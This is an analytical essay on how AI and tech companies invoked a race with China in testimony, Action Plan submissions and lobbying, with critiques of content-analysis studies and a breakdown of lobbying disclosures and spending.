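In April 2018 the Senate questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Zuckerberg warned that if the United States restricted technologies such as facial recognition, it would "fall behind Chinese competitors" that operated under different rules. Senator Dan Sullivan, hoping to hear praise for American capitalism, asked whether he could have started Facebook from a dorm room in China. Zuckerberg replied that China had some very strong internet companies,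 and later called them a strategic and competitive threat. Quartz's *Zuckerberg's talking points*, which drew on photographs of his notes, shows that he had also prepared an answer about breaking up Facebook. It said that American technology companies were a key asset and that a breakup would strengthen Chinese ones.

The rules he was resisting concerned privacy and competition, not AI safety. Others were using the argument to ask for money. The New Yorker reported that in 2017, the year of China's national AI plan, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. The journalist Yi-Ling Liu retells the story in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. One of the officials concluded that Altman was making a sales pitch. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of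 Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI. Scale won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. Wang had an obvious interest in the claim, but it could still be true.

In a 2023 essay, Andreessen dismissed most fears about AI as panic but named one danger he took seriously: "The single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance." He argued that China sees AI as a means of authoritarian population control and intends to spread that vision across the world, in a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2023). His remedy was to drive Western AI to "absolute global dominance", and he ended with "We win, they lose", according to Fortune (2023). The slogan was Ronald Reagan's, about the Soviet Union, so the resemblance to Entman's cold war frame was deliberate. Zuckerberg had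 cited China in 2018 as a reason to regulate lightly, but Andreessen presented it as the largest AI risk. By that reasoning, a safety rule that slows developers is itself a source of danger.

In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, Wang ran a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post that read, "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." A QR code linked to a letter with a five-point plan. DeepSeek had released R1 the day before the advertisement ran, and David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, cited the model as proof that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's AI order.

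### The submissions to the AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House invited proposals for an AI Action Plan. It asked how to sustain American dominance in AI and how to avoid "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, lists 10,068 responses. Because the White House had asked about dominance, talk of leadership in the replies is weak evidence of what companies would have stressed unprompted. The policies they linked to leadership are better evidence of their priorities.

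OpenAI (2025) sent a fifteen-page document signed by Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs. The company made five groups of requests and connected each one to China.

| Request | Main terms | Connection to China |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | A voluntary partnership with the Commerce Department, in return for liability protection and relief from state rules on frontier models | State laws are easier to enforce against American firms, so China benefits from the gap |
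| Export controls | Keep China cut off, loosen limits for most other countries, seek global bans on Huawei chips | China will push DeepSeek and Huawei on countries that need AI tools |
| Copyright | Keep training on copyrighted works lawful as fair use | Chinese developers will use the works regardless |
| Infrastructure | Purchase guarantees, tax credits, faster permits, a possible national security waiver from environmental review | Investment will otherwise flow to projects that the Chinese Communist Party backs |
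| Government adoption | Faster security approvals and clearances, custom models for national security agencies | China has ambitious targets for AI in its administration and military |

Preemption of state laws matters most for safety regulation. OpenAI proposed that companies could volunteer to share information and let federal agencies test their models, in exchange for exemption from state rules on frontier model security. Its example of such rules was SB 1047, California's failed safety bill. It acknowledged in a footnote that overriding state laws would take an act of Congress. OpenAI's claim that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones is partly right, since California can fine OpenAI far more easily than DeepSeek and cannot recall a Chinese model that people have already downloaded. But the same is true of almost any American law, so the case for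 preemption depends on how much state laws burden American companies. OpenAI counted 781 state AI bills introduced that year but did not estimate how much any of them would slow it down.

On copyright it was blunter. If Chinese developers had unfettered access to data and American ones lost fair use, OpenAI wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over." That skips a step, because American companies could also pay for licenses, and the submission gave no figure for what licensing would cost or how much worse the models would be. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* called the claim absurd. (Its columnist disclosed a boyfriend at Anthropic and a podcast at the New York Times, which was suing OpenAI.)

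OpenAI made the compatible claims that the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model was at best on par with several American models and that R1 showed the American lead to be narrow and shrinking. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group told GZERO Media (2025) that bringing up Chinese models was a "competitive play" by a company threatened by cheap open models. The timing supports at least part of that reading. OpenAI said its proposals came from, or updated, its Economic Blueprint, first published a week before R1 came out, so R1 gave it a new argument for requests it was already making. In October 2025 OpenAI extended the argument to electricity, comparing the 51 gigawatts of generating capacity that the United States had added in a year with China's 429.

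Google (2025) argued more from competition in general than from China in particular. It wrote that "we are in a global AI competition" and that policy would decide the result. It wanted Congress to preempt state laws on frontier models, and complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks". It also wanted looser export rules, arguing that Biden's rules put heavy burdens on American cloud providers, which include Google. Google mentioned China by name when discussing patents, warning that foreign holders of wrongly granted patents could block American developers.

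Meta wanted the White House to leave open weights unrestricted. Its *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (November 2024) argued that the world would settle on one open standard whether or not the United States took part, and that this standard should be American. In its later submission to the White House, Meta said more directly that open models were "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China" and that export controls on them would leave DeepSeek to set the standard. Platformer pointed out that Meta did not mention researchers who had used its Llama model to build applications for the Chinese military.

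Anthropic (2025) started from the same goal, American "dominance and leadership", and asked for more government involvement. It wanted federal agencies to be able to test any powerful model, foreign or domestic, for national security risks, and it asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that did such testing. It too cited R1 as evidence, because the model had answered most of Anthropic's questions about making biological weapons even when the questioner's malice was obvious. Anthropic wrote that if testing found critical risks, the law should require developers to test. It also made commercial requests, asking for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 and for the government to find every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video and add AI to it.

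Platformer compared Anthropic's wrapping of safety proposals in national security language to hiding a dog's pill in peanut butter. The comparison seems fair, and OpenAI's tactic is similar. Both companies cited a Chinese model that had alarmed Washington as support for policies they already favored.

### Two versions of the race

*When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Liu, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how technology companies and investors have used the race with China as an argument since 2017, and which policies they wanted from it. According to Liu's summary for Transformer, the paper uses testimony, advertisements and policy submissions as evidence of what companies argued. Contracts, investments and donations indicate what they stood to gain, and job histories connect them to the officials who made policy. The central finding is that "the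 race" meant different things under Biden and Trump, and that different companies were closest to the White House under each.

Under Biden, the race with China was a race to AGI. The idea had spread among officials and advisers that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain a lasting advantage. If so, a lead of a few months could be decisive, and it makes sense to deny a rival computing power. In October 2022 the administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Technology analyst Paul Triolo writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that the early worry was about anyone misusing AI, and that it narrowed to China during 2021 and 2022. The federal commission chaired by Eric Schmidt had urged tighter controls. Amodei did too, proposing in an October 2024 essay that democracies scale up AI quickly,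 keep key chips from their rivals, and then offer a share of the benefits to countries willing to liberalize.

Biden administration officials believed the United States was racing China on AI, and they still ordered developers to share safety test results. Believing in the race therefore does not always lead to deregulation.

Under Trump, several officials doubted that AGI was near. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea a distraction. The administration's aim became to spread American chips, models and standards as widely as possible, so that, in Sacks's words, "the world runs on the American technology stack". The Action Plan of July 2025 pursued this aim through faster permits for data centers, more government purchasing, fewer regulatory barriers and pressure on states not to pass AI rules. The change also suited chipmakers that wanted to sell abroad. Phenomenal World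 (2025) attributes it partly to this, arguing that American technology executives had reached the limit of what export restrictions could earn them.

The officials' job histories complicate the account. Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, Sacks was a technology investor, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been an executive at Scale AI. Officials like these may have brought the race argument into government with them, in which case no company needed to persuade them. The policies matched the companies' arguments, and the companies profited, but the history cannot show what the same officials would have done if nobody had mentioned China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, did tell Liu that it was an open secret in Washington that you could "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". This is her own observation,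 and nobody has tested the claim in that form.

Hashim and Liu, who wrote the study, both have ties to Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, as Liu disclosed. The foundation provides most of the funding for Transformer, which Hashim edits, and also funds the center where Liu is a resident journalist. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it funded two research organizations that Liu credits with shaping Biden's chip policy, and it once gave OpenAI $30 million. Critics and promoters of the race argument have therefore received money from the same foundation. Anyone can check the quotations and contracts, which are public, but readers might reasonably be more cautious about which companies the study examines most closely and about its conclusion that the race argument is doing damage.

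### One premise, opposite demands

Altman and Amodei agree that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI before authoritarian states do, as Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). Altman, Amodei and other executives disagree about what this view implies.

The dispute over chip exports is the clearest example. Anthropic's submission asked the government to ban sales to China of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. It also asked for a lower limit on orders exempt from review. At the time, a buyer in many countries could order up to 1,700 advanced chips, worth about $40 million, without review. Nvidia called export controls "misguided" and said America wins by sharing its technology with the world. In September 2025, when the administration was planning to allow some sales in return for 15 percent of the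 revenue, Amodei said the country was "mortgaging our future", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, accepted controls on the most advanced chips but wanted American technology used around the world.

The dispute over chip export controls reflects a factual disagreement. Amodei thinks chips are the scarce input that holds Chinese developers back, while Nvidia and Sacks think China will build its own chips if it can't get American ones. The companies' views fit their business interests, since Nvidia and AMD lose sales under the controls, and Anthropic sells no chips and competes with Chinese models.

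People who agree that the United States must beat China also disagree about safety rules. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, told the Axios event that beating China had to come before regulating AI. After a House hearing in June 2025, a member sent written questions to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, contrasting R1 with Claude, which refused the same dangerous requests. The member asked how Congress could require or encourage safety evaluations of foreign AI systems. Clark (2025) replied that DeepSeek had probably obtained its chips before the controls of October 2023 took effect. If so, R1 is not evidence that the controls fail. Evaluating only foreign models would be convenient for an American developer, but Anthropic also supported transparency standards for AI development, which it called crucial to American leadership in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*.

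In April 2026, *Why Open Source AI Will Determine America's Future*, from the open-model investor Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argued that Biden's preference for closed models had let China capture open-source AI. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* similarly argued that leadership should be judged by whether an open ecosystem reaches every sector, not by one frontier model. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs open models.

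A lawmaker can agree that the United States must beat China without being committed to any particular rule. Each company adds its own claim about what winning means, and that claim reflects its interests.

### Is there a race?

The careful version of the race argument is that AI will add to economic and military power, that China is a capable competitor whose government uses AI for surveillance and censorship, and that American rules do not bind Chinese developers. A rule that slows American companies would then shift influence toward China without making the world's AI any safer. A lead may even help safety, since a country well ahead can slow down and test without falling behind. This argument does not require the race to have a finish line or China to have a secret project.

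There is good evidence that the competition is real. China's 2017 plan set the 2030 goal, and its latest five-year plan, from March 2026, mentions exploring paths to general AI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the Bank of China's announcement of a trillion yuan in AI investment and a report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid traveling to the United States. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a measure from Stanford's AI Index on which the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. By October 2026 the strongest open-weight models were Chinese.

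Some who accept that the US and China are competing over AI see more than one race. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, and Jim Mitre count at least five, including races to innovate, to bring AI into the economy and to shape the technology other countries use. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees two, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers, and considers both barely controlled.

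Critics reply first that China is not running the race Washington describes. Its main national strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and focuses on using AI across industries, partly to cope with an aging population. The government has made no concerted move to centralize computing power, which a state AGI project would need. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion when Liu wrote, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. In October 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) judged that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Public plans are imperfect evidence of intentions, and Chinese labs may be spending less because they cannot get the chips.

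This reply weakens the Biden-era version of the race more than Trump's. If China is concentrating on adoption, Americans who fear losing on adoption are worried about the right contest. *America Can Still Lose the AI Race*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes that case, and RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* recommends preparing for a long contest over diffusion instead of a sprint to AGI. But a contest over adoption is a weaker reason to oppose safety regulation, because testing and reporting rules for developers of advanced models fall on a few companies, while adoption depends on thousands of hospitals, factories and schools.

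Ó hÉigeartaigh raised a different objection in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes at length. He wrote that the actual race to AGI is between mostly American companies and "is being run against each other". If he is right, none of them would lose its place under a federal rule that bound them all equally, and their fear of falling behind would be an argument for common rules. But Chinese labs could benefit from an American slowdown even if they aren't aiming at AGI. How much they would benefit depends on how close they are and how long the delay is.

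Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls the willingness to give up oversight for speed the "Regulation Sacrifice." He argues that even if the race is real, the sacrifice would be worthwhile only if it produced a lasting lead, regulation seriously slowed innovation, and the country ended up more secure. He thinks none of these conditions holds. In his view, leads vanish within months because AI capabilities spread quickly. He also argues that clear rules can attract investment by reducing uncertainty, and a 2017 review of research on environmental regulation found generally small effects on competitiveness. Finally, he argues that deregulation would make it easier for adversaries to use AI in information warfare, and eventually in making biological weapons.

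Abiri's argument about how much regulation slows companies is the least secure, because the evidence comes largely from other industries, and an emissions standard is a loose guide to the burden of a mandatory model evaluation. The shrinking gap can also support either side, since Abiri takes it as evidence that speed brings very little advantage, while OpenAI took it as evidence that the United States had no time to spare. An estimate of how long regulation would delay companies would help settle this. A disclosure rule that took up a few employees' time would be a minor burden even in a close race, but a licensing rule that held back each model for a year would not.

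Rendall and his colleagues think the companies have left out the largest danger. A race raises the risk of being overtaken and the risk of war, as earlier arms races did, and it adds the danger that people lose control of systems more intelligent than they are. If that happened, it would not matter which country had finished first. Racing may also bring about the rivalry it assumes. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the Action Plan, which opens with a line about a race for global dominance, was released. A Chinese participant told the meeting that the plan had made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

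## Counts of these arguments in hearings, public comments and the news

Quotations from executives prove that companies made the race and democratization arguments, but anyone who collects quotations can choose the most striking ones. Content analysis is more systematic. Researchers decide which texts are relevant, draw a sample, and write a codebook, which is a list of labels with definitions. Two or more coders label the same texts separately, then compare their results and settle disagreements. The counts could change with a different sample or with coders who applied the labels differently.

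### Narratives in news articles

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) coded 100 news articles for signs of corporate capture, in which regulation comes to serve companies instead of the public. They looked for 27 mechanisms of influence, from lobbying and political contributions to hype and retaliation against whistleblowers, and found 249 instances. The two most common groups were influence over public debate and knowledge, and evasion of existing laws on antitrust, privacy, copyright and labor, so many of the instances have little to do with messaging.

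The coders also recorded narratives used to justify capture. They found at least one in 49 articles and sorted the narratives into eleven types. "Regulation stifles innovation" appeared in 16 articles, complaints about red tape in 15, competitiveness in 12 and inconsistent rules in 7. National interest, which covers the AI race and warnings about falling behind, ranked third, so it appeared in 12 to 15 articles. The eleven types don't include democratization or open-source release. The closest is a rare claim that regulation limits freedoms and rights. In this sample, companies and officials opposed rules mostly with common business lobbying arguments.

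The team drew 25 articles at random from a hundred that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 articles in the sample were Reuters stories from three periods around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, between October 2023 and March 2025. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the forum articles and 3 percent of the Reuters ones. People who study corporate influence tend to share articles about it, so the Reuters figures are the better guide to ordinary coverage. Even the Reuters stories were filtered, because the team kept only those with words such as "openai", "antitrust" or "regulat" in the headline.

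Two members of the team labeled each article. They chose the same mechanisms for 21 articles, shared at least one for another 44, and had none in common for 35. Identical labels are unlikely with 27 to choose from, but a complete mismatch on about a third of the articles means that much of the coding was interpretation. The pairs then discussed every disagreement and dropped labels they could not agree on. For example, one coder had marked a partnership between Mistral and a German defense company as economic coercion of government, but the team decided that coercion required an explicit threat and removed the label. These discussions produced an agreed list, but they cannot show that a different team would have reached the same one.

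Several categories also assume wrongdoing. "Playing victim" covers any industry complaint about unfair rules, whether or not the rules are unfair. "Ethics washing" requires the coder to judge that a company's safety claims are not backed by meaningful action. Lobbying counts whether it is for or against regulation, so a company pressing for mandatory tests would add to the total. Coders found capture in all but 11 articles, which were all from Reuters, and definitions this broad made a high count likely.

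Birhane and colleagues write that their study "does not seek to quantify the extent to which capture occurs" and cannot show whether the mechanisms affected regulation. They still call capture an emergency, which the counts alone cannot support. In the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, one of the researchers said the team could not draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens losing influence, though the first "certainly seems to hint at" the second.

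News articles measure companies' arguments only indirectly, because journalists decide whom to quote. Birhane and colleagues cite two counts of quotations. Jonathan Tanner and John Bryden examined 1,000 articles about AI in 2023 and found that journalists quoted corporate figures far more than anyone else. No civil society voice was among the 25 most quoted people and organizations. In a 2024 study of the New York Times, 67 percent of quotations came from representatives of technology companies and 6 percent from civil society. The newspaper tended to present industry insiders as experts and outsiders as skeptics. These figures are good evidence that companies have easier access to readers. They don't show what companies argued, and in 2023 some of the most quoted executives were warning about AI's dangers.

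### Witnesses and senators

Leach studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Eight witnesses worked for technology companies: Altman, Amodei, executives from IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia, and the heads of three smaller firms, who spoke about election deepfakes. Two others, Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, were professors with industry ties and prominent critics of how companies were releasing AI. Three witnesses had left the industry, four were other academics or policy advisers, three represented media businesses, and one was New Hampshire's secretary of state. Leach overstates the industry's share in writing that the participants "overwhelmingly" represented it, since even counting the two critics and three former insiders gives only 13 of 21.

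Leach did the coding alone, marking passages of about three lines and grouping them into themes. She identified three ideas that industry witnesses and senators shared: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies advance the nation's values. She supported each with representative quotations rather than counts, so her study can't show how often either group expressed these ideas or how many senators objected.

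Her quotations also make it possible to check who spoke first, since the hearings have dates.

| Idea | Senator | Witness whose words Leach compares | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI may help cure cancer and stop climate change | Richard Blumenthal, July 2023 | Altman, May 2023 | Witness |
| The AI genie is out of the bottle | Cory Booker, May 2023 | William Dally of Nvidia, September 2023 | Senator |
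| The United States is competing with China's system | Chris Coons, May 2023 | Dally, September 2023; Rijul Gupta of DeepMedia, April 2024 | Senator |

The cancer example fits the idea that senators picked up industry claims. Altman had said that OpenAI's systems could not yet do these things, but Blumenthal, who chaired that hearing, left out the qualification when he listed them as productive uses. The other two senators, however, cannot have taken their words from testimony that came months later. They may have heard the same ideas from companies elsewhere or from the news, or may have already believed them.

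A senator could share an idea with the industry and still support regulation. Blumenthal dismissed a pause in AI development, saying "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the moment to a gold rush with too few law enforcers. Leach reads this as a belief in inevitability that closed off serious limits. Yet Blumenthal's belief that AI is unstoppable led him to want more regulation of it. That September, he and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed an independent body to license the developers of advanced models.

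### Public comments

Comments to government agencies are closer to the companies' own words than news articles are, and the largest collection is for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. NITRD published 10,068 responses after removing duplicates and irrelevant submissions. Most came from individuals, and the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counted about 755 from organizations. The mix depends partly on how a government asks. *Lost in Translation* (2025), which compared consultations in three countries, found that individuals made up 36 percent of those who answered a similar call in Australia and firms about 24 percent.

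*The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) used a language model to sort all the Action Plan responses. The model gave each one up to two "worldviews" from a list of six: accelerationist, responsible AI advocate, open AI innovator, safety advocate, public interest AI and national security hawk. The researchers also read 45 submissions closely. Internet platforms, venture capital firms and the developers of the most advanced models tended to be accelerationists, while older business suppliers such as IBM and Microsoft more often talked about responsible AI. Few companies advocated for safety, with Anthropic the notable exception.

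The categories make it hard to count the three arguments of this debate separately. The instructions to the model list "compete with China" as a typical accelerationist phrase but put talk of a global AI race under national security. They treat "democratize" as a sign of an open AI innovator, though OpenAI uses the word for a service it hosts. The groups are also uneven. The researchers counted 16 responses from Big Tech, 249 from smaller technology companies and investors, and 9,318 from "civil society". That last group included experienced lobbyists as well as charities and citizens, because it covered individuals, trade associations and large companies outside technology such as JPMorgan Chase.

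The model also discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague, including one that called AI "a huckster scam". It assigned only one worldview to another 463, many of which strongly opposed AI, often over the use of copyrighted work. A filter that keeps only detailed policy proposals understates this hostility. To check the sorting, Carvão and colleagues compared two language models, which agreed on about 99 percent of the group labels and 85 percent of the worldviews. Their agreement was higher than that of the human coders of the news articles, but the models were choosing from six labels and may make the same mistakes.

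Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, counted evidence instead of arguments. They gathered 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, then kept 2,664 after removing duplicates and anything shorter than two pages. A language model extracted the sources that each comment cited, and the researchers checked its work against comments they had labeled by hand. They measured their own agreement with kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

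κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders agree 85 percent of the time when guessing would give 50 percent agreement, kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.7. The team's kappa for citations, which are much easier to recognize than ethics washing, was 0.71 for where each one begins and ends and a perfect 1.0 for its type.

In comments of equal length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual firms, which may mean companies leave legal argument to the groups representing them.

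In public comments alone, Tran and colleagues found little support for the common theory that well-funded companies influence regulators by overwhelming them with technical information. But companies have other ways to reach officials, and a business that expects a private meeting has less reason to cite many sources in a public comment. The researchers also could not measure whether any citation changed a rule. Their description of civil society groups as "honest brokers", who keep a range of policy options open, goes further than the data, because a group can cite many kinds of sources and choose all of them to support one position.

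### Do matching words mean influence?

Companies may have shaped the Action Plan if it repeats what they asked for. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the plan with the comments using topic modeling, in which software finds groups of words that tend to occur together. It found that the plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development. Individuals had written more about AI's effects on their lives, and the plan gave those concerns less space. But a shared topic doesn't show that the plan agreed with the companies, because a letter demanding that Washington override state laws and a letter opposing it would use many of the same words.

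In *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, Georgetown University student Rishi Dinesh compares company requests with the Action Plan's provisions and argues that the similarities are not a coincidence, because federal law requires agencies to consider comments. But that requirement applies to binding rules, and the plan was a policy document. Even in rulemaking, an agency may discuss a comment without following it. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

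A match between a company's messaging and what officials say or write is stronger evidence of lobbying when the match would be unlikely otherwise. Suppose 80 percent of officials who meet AI lobbyists mention a race with China, as do 60 percent of those who never meet one. An official's mention of the race then raises the odds that the official met a lobbyist by only a third (0.8 / 0.6 ≈ 1.33). If an unusual provision appears in 10 percent of plans when a company has asked for it and 0.5 percent when nobody has, finding it multiplies the odds that a company asked for it by 20. These percentages are invented, but they show why a detailed provision is better evidence than a popular phrase.

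By that standard, Dinesh's best evidence concerns construction permits. Meta asked for a nationwide permit for data centers and faster treatment under a section of the Clean Water Act, and the plan includes both. It also includes the exemptions from environmental review that OpenAI requested. His argument about open models is weaker. He credits the plan's support for them largely to Meta because he says no other top AI company raised the issue, but Carvão and colleagues quote IBM's submission, which makes the same case at length.

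Dinesh cites export controls as a case where companies lost, because Google, OpenAI and Meta had wanted looser rules and the plan called for stronger enforcement. But Anthropic had asked for tighter controls. There were thousands of submissions on both sides of most questions, so almost any decision would match some of them. Researchers could test influence better by looking at requests that only companies made, and checking whether officials had taken the same position before receiving them.

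### Safety language used against regulation

All these counts assume that talk of speed and competition favors light regulation and that talk of safety favors strict regulation. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) challenge that assumption, arguing that companies can use protective technologies and safety research to steer lawmakers toward voluntary standards.

Their clearest example is the testing of models for dangerous abilities. Companies describe these tests as rigorous enough to support their own safety policies, which require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level. They also describe the science as too young for detailed law. OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that methods of evaluating risk were "nascent" and that public effort should go into improving them. In 2024 Amodei used the same word when discussing California's SB 1047, and called the early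 state of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Companies then help fund the research meant to develop the science, so voluntary commitments can remain the accepted answer while that work continues.

Open-source release can work in a similar way. In 2021 Google asked European lawmakers to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, arguing that it was critical to innovation, and the final law exempts much of it. The exemption gives companies a reason to call a model open even when they withhold its training data. Other supporters of open-source software also wanted the exemption, so Google's influence on it is uncertain.

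Yew and Judge chose their examples to illustrate a mechanism. They did not sample company statements or count how many used safety in this way, and they do not argue that safety tests fail to protect people or that companies describe them dishonestly. The tests may also really have been immature, in which case a detailed law might have required the wrong ones.

Coding arguments by vocabulary can obscure the policy a company wants. Carvão and colleagues class IBM as a responsible AI advocate because it wrote about transparency and documentation, yet IBM wanted voluntary assessments instead of mandatory outside audits. A codebook could avoid this by recording a company's stated reason and the rule it wants separately. Anthropic's record shows why both matter, since the company used safety language to argue against detailed legislation in 2024 and to support a conditional testing requirement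 a year later.

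## Lobbying disclosures

Anthropic's changing arguments are easy to follow because the company published them. Companies' private meetings with legislators and officials leave an official trace mainly in the disclosures that lobbyists in Washington file every three months.

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a company with its own lobbyists reports what it spent on lobbying, and an outside lobbying firm files a separate report on each client with the fees it earned. Both give good-faith estimates, rounded to the nearest $10,000. People count as lobbyists for a client only if they make more than one contact with covered officials and spend at least a fifth of their time for that client on lobbying, so a chief executive who visits a few senators is usually not listed as a lobbyist.

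### One report, line by line

Anthropic filed its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April through June on July 20, 2026. The entries below come from that report, except for the amount, which comes from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

| Line on the form | What Anthropic entered |
|---|---|
| 13. Expenses | $1.97 million |
| 15. General issue areas | Seven codes, for computers, science, defense, health, consumer safety, energy and labor |
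| 16. Specific issues | Twelve numbered bills, the annual defense bill, the federal budget, a chip export rule, and general phrases such as "Matters related to Artificial Intelligence Oversight" |
| 17. Bodies contacted | House, Senate, White House Office, Commerce Department, Treasury Department |
| 18. Lobbyists | Seven names |

The $1.97 million covers all the subjects Anthropic lobbied on. Companies do not have to divide their spending by subject on the form, and Anthropic entered the same long list of issues under both computers and science. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how much went to lobbying on safety rules and how much to lobbying on health care or electricity.

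Line 16 is the most detailed, but it has almost nothing about Anthropic's position. For the GUARD Act, a Senate bill that would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors, Anthropic wrote only "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence," which doesn't show whether it wanted the bill passed, amended or dropped. Readers can make a good guess about its position on the chip export bills, but only because Anthropic has publicly asked for tighter controls. Anthropic did not list preemption by name, although the House draft on it became public that June. Lobbying either for or against the draft would fit under "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards."

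Filers can state a position on the form. In Congress.wiki's *2025 fourth_quarter Filing*, an organization wrote that it had lobbied "in support of" a ban on stock trading by members of Congress. AI developers rarely disclose this much, and some disclose less than Anthropic. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026), for the last quarter of 2025, lists $890,000 and four lobbyists but no bills. The subjects listed under computers were "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright." Trump signed his order against state AI laws that quarter. Filings from an earlier OpenAI engagement, listed in ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, named four bills, including one on deceptive AI in elections.

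The reports are more useful for learning who the lobbyists are, because new lobbyists must list their recent government jobs. Anthropic added three in the first quarter of 2026. One had been President Biden's liaison to the Senate until January 2025, and another had been deputy chief of staff to a House member until January 2026. These hires fit Culpepper's account of quiet politics, since former staff know which colleagues will draft a provision and how to reach them. Their job histories don't show what they asked for as lobbyists.

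### The growth in AI lobbying

In *Generative Influence*, a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched House lobbying records for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles or data centers. They found that 3,570 lobbyists reported such work in 2025, or 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, up from 1,332, or 11 percent, in 2022.

The number of lobbyists working on AI rose 168 percent in three years. The number of lobbyist-client pairs rose 265 percent, from 1,672 to 6,110. A lobbyist with five clients counts once in the first figure and five times in the second. The second is a better measure of demand for AI lobbying, but it does not mean that the number of lobbyists more than tripled.

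Both figures count mentions, so a hospital lobbyist who raised AI once counts as much as one who worked on it all year. Part of the rise probably reflects new wording for existing work, since an analysis published in Truthout describes defense contractors adding AI to lobbying they already did. The shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls, for example, tied AI to unmanned vessels. The search also misses some lobbying, because a company that wrote "energy infrastructure" may have meant data centers.

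Public Citizen, which campaigns for regulation, claims that the surge in lobbying "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI," but its counts cannot establish that. Corporations and their trade groups made up 82 percent of the pairs, but that share includes companies that asked for rules, such as Anthropic.

Lobbying firms' fees have grown too. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the last quarter. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reports more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36 percent from a year earlier. These figures can't belong to the same series, because 36 percent growth implies about $39 million in early 2025, more than the record reported for the end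 of that year. The growth rates are probably safer to use than the totals.

### What six companies spent

The largest technology companies still spend far more than the specialist AI developers, though the gap has narrowed.

| Company | All of 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $16.6 million | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | about $3 million |
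| Nvidia | $4.9 million | $1.25 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $3.0 million | $1.2 million |

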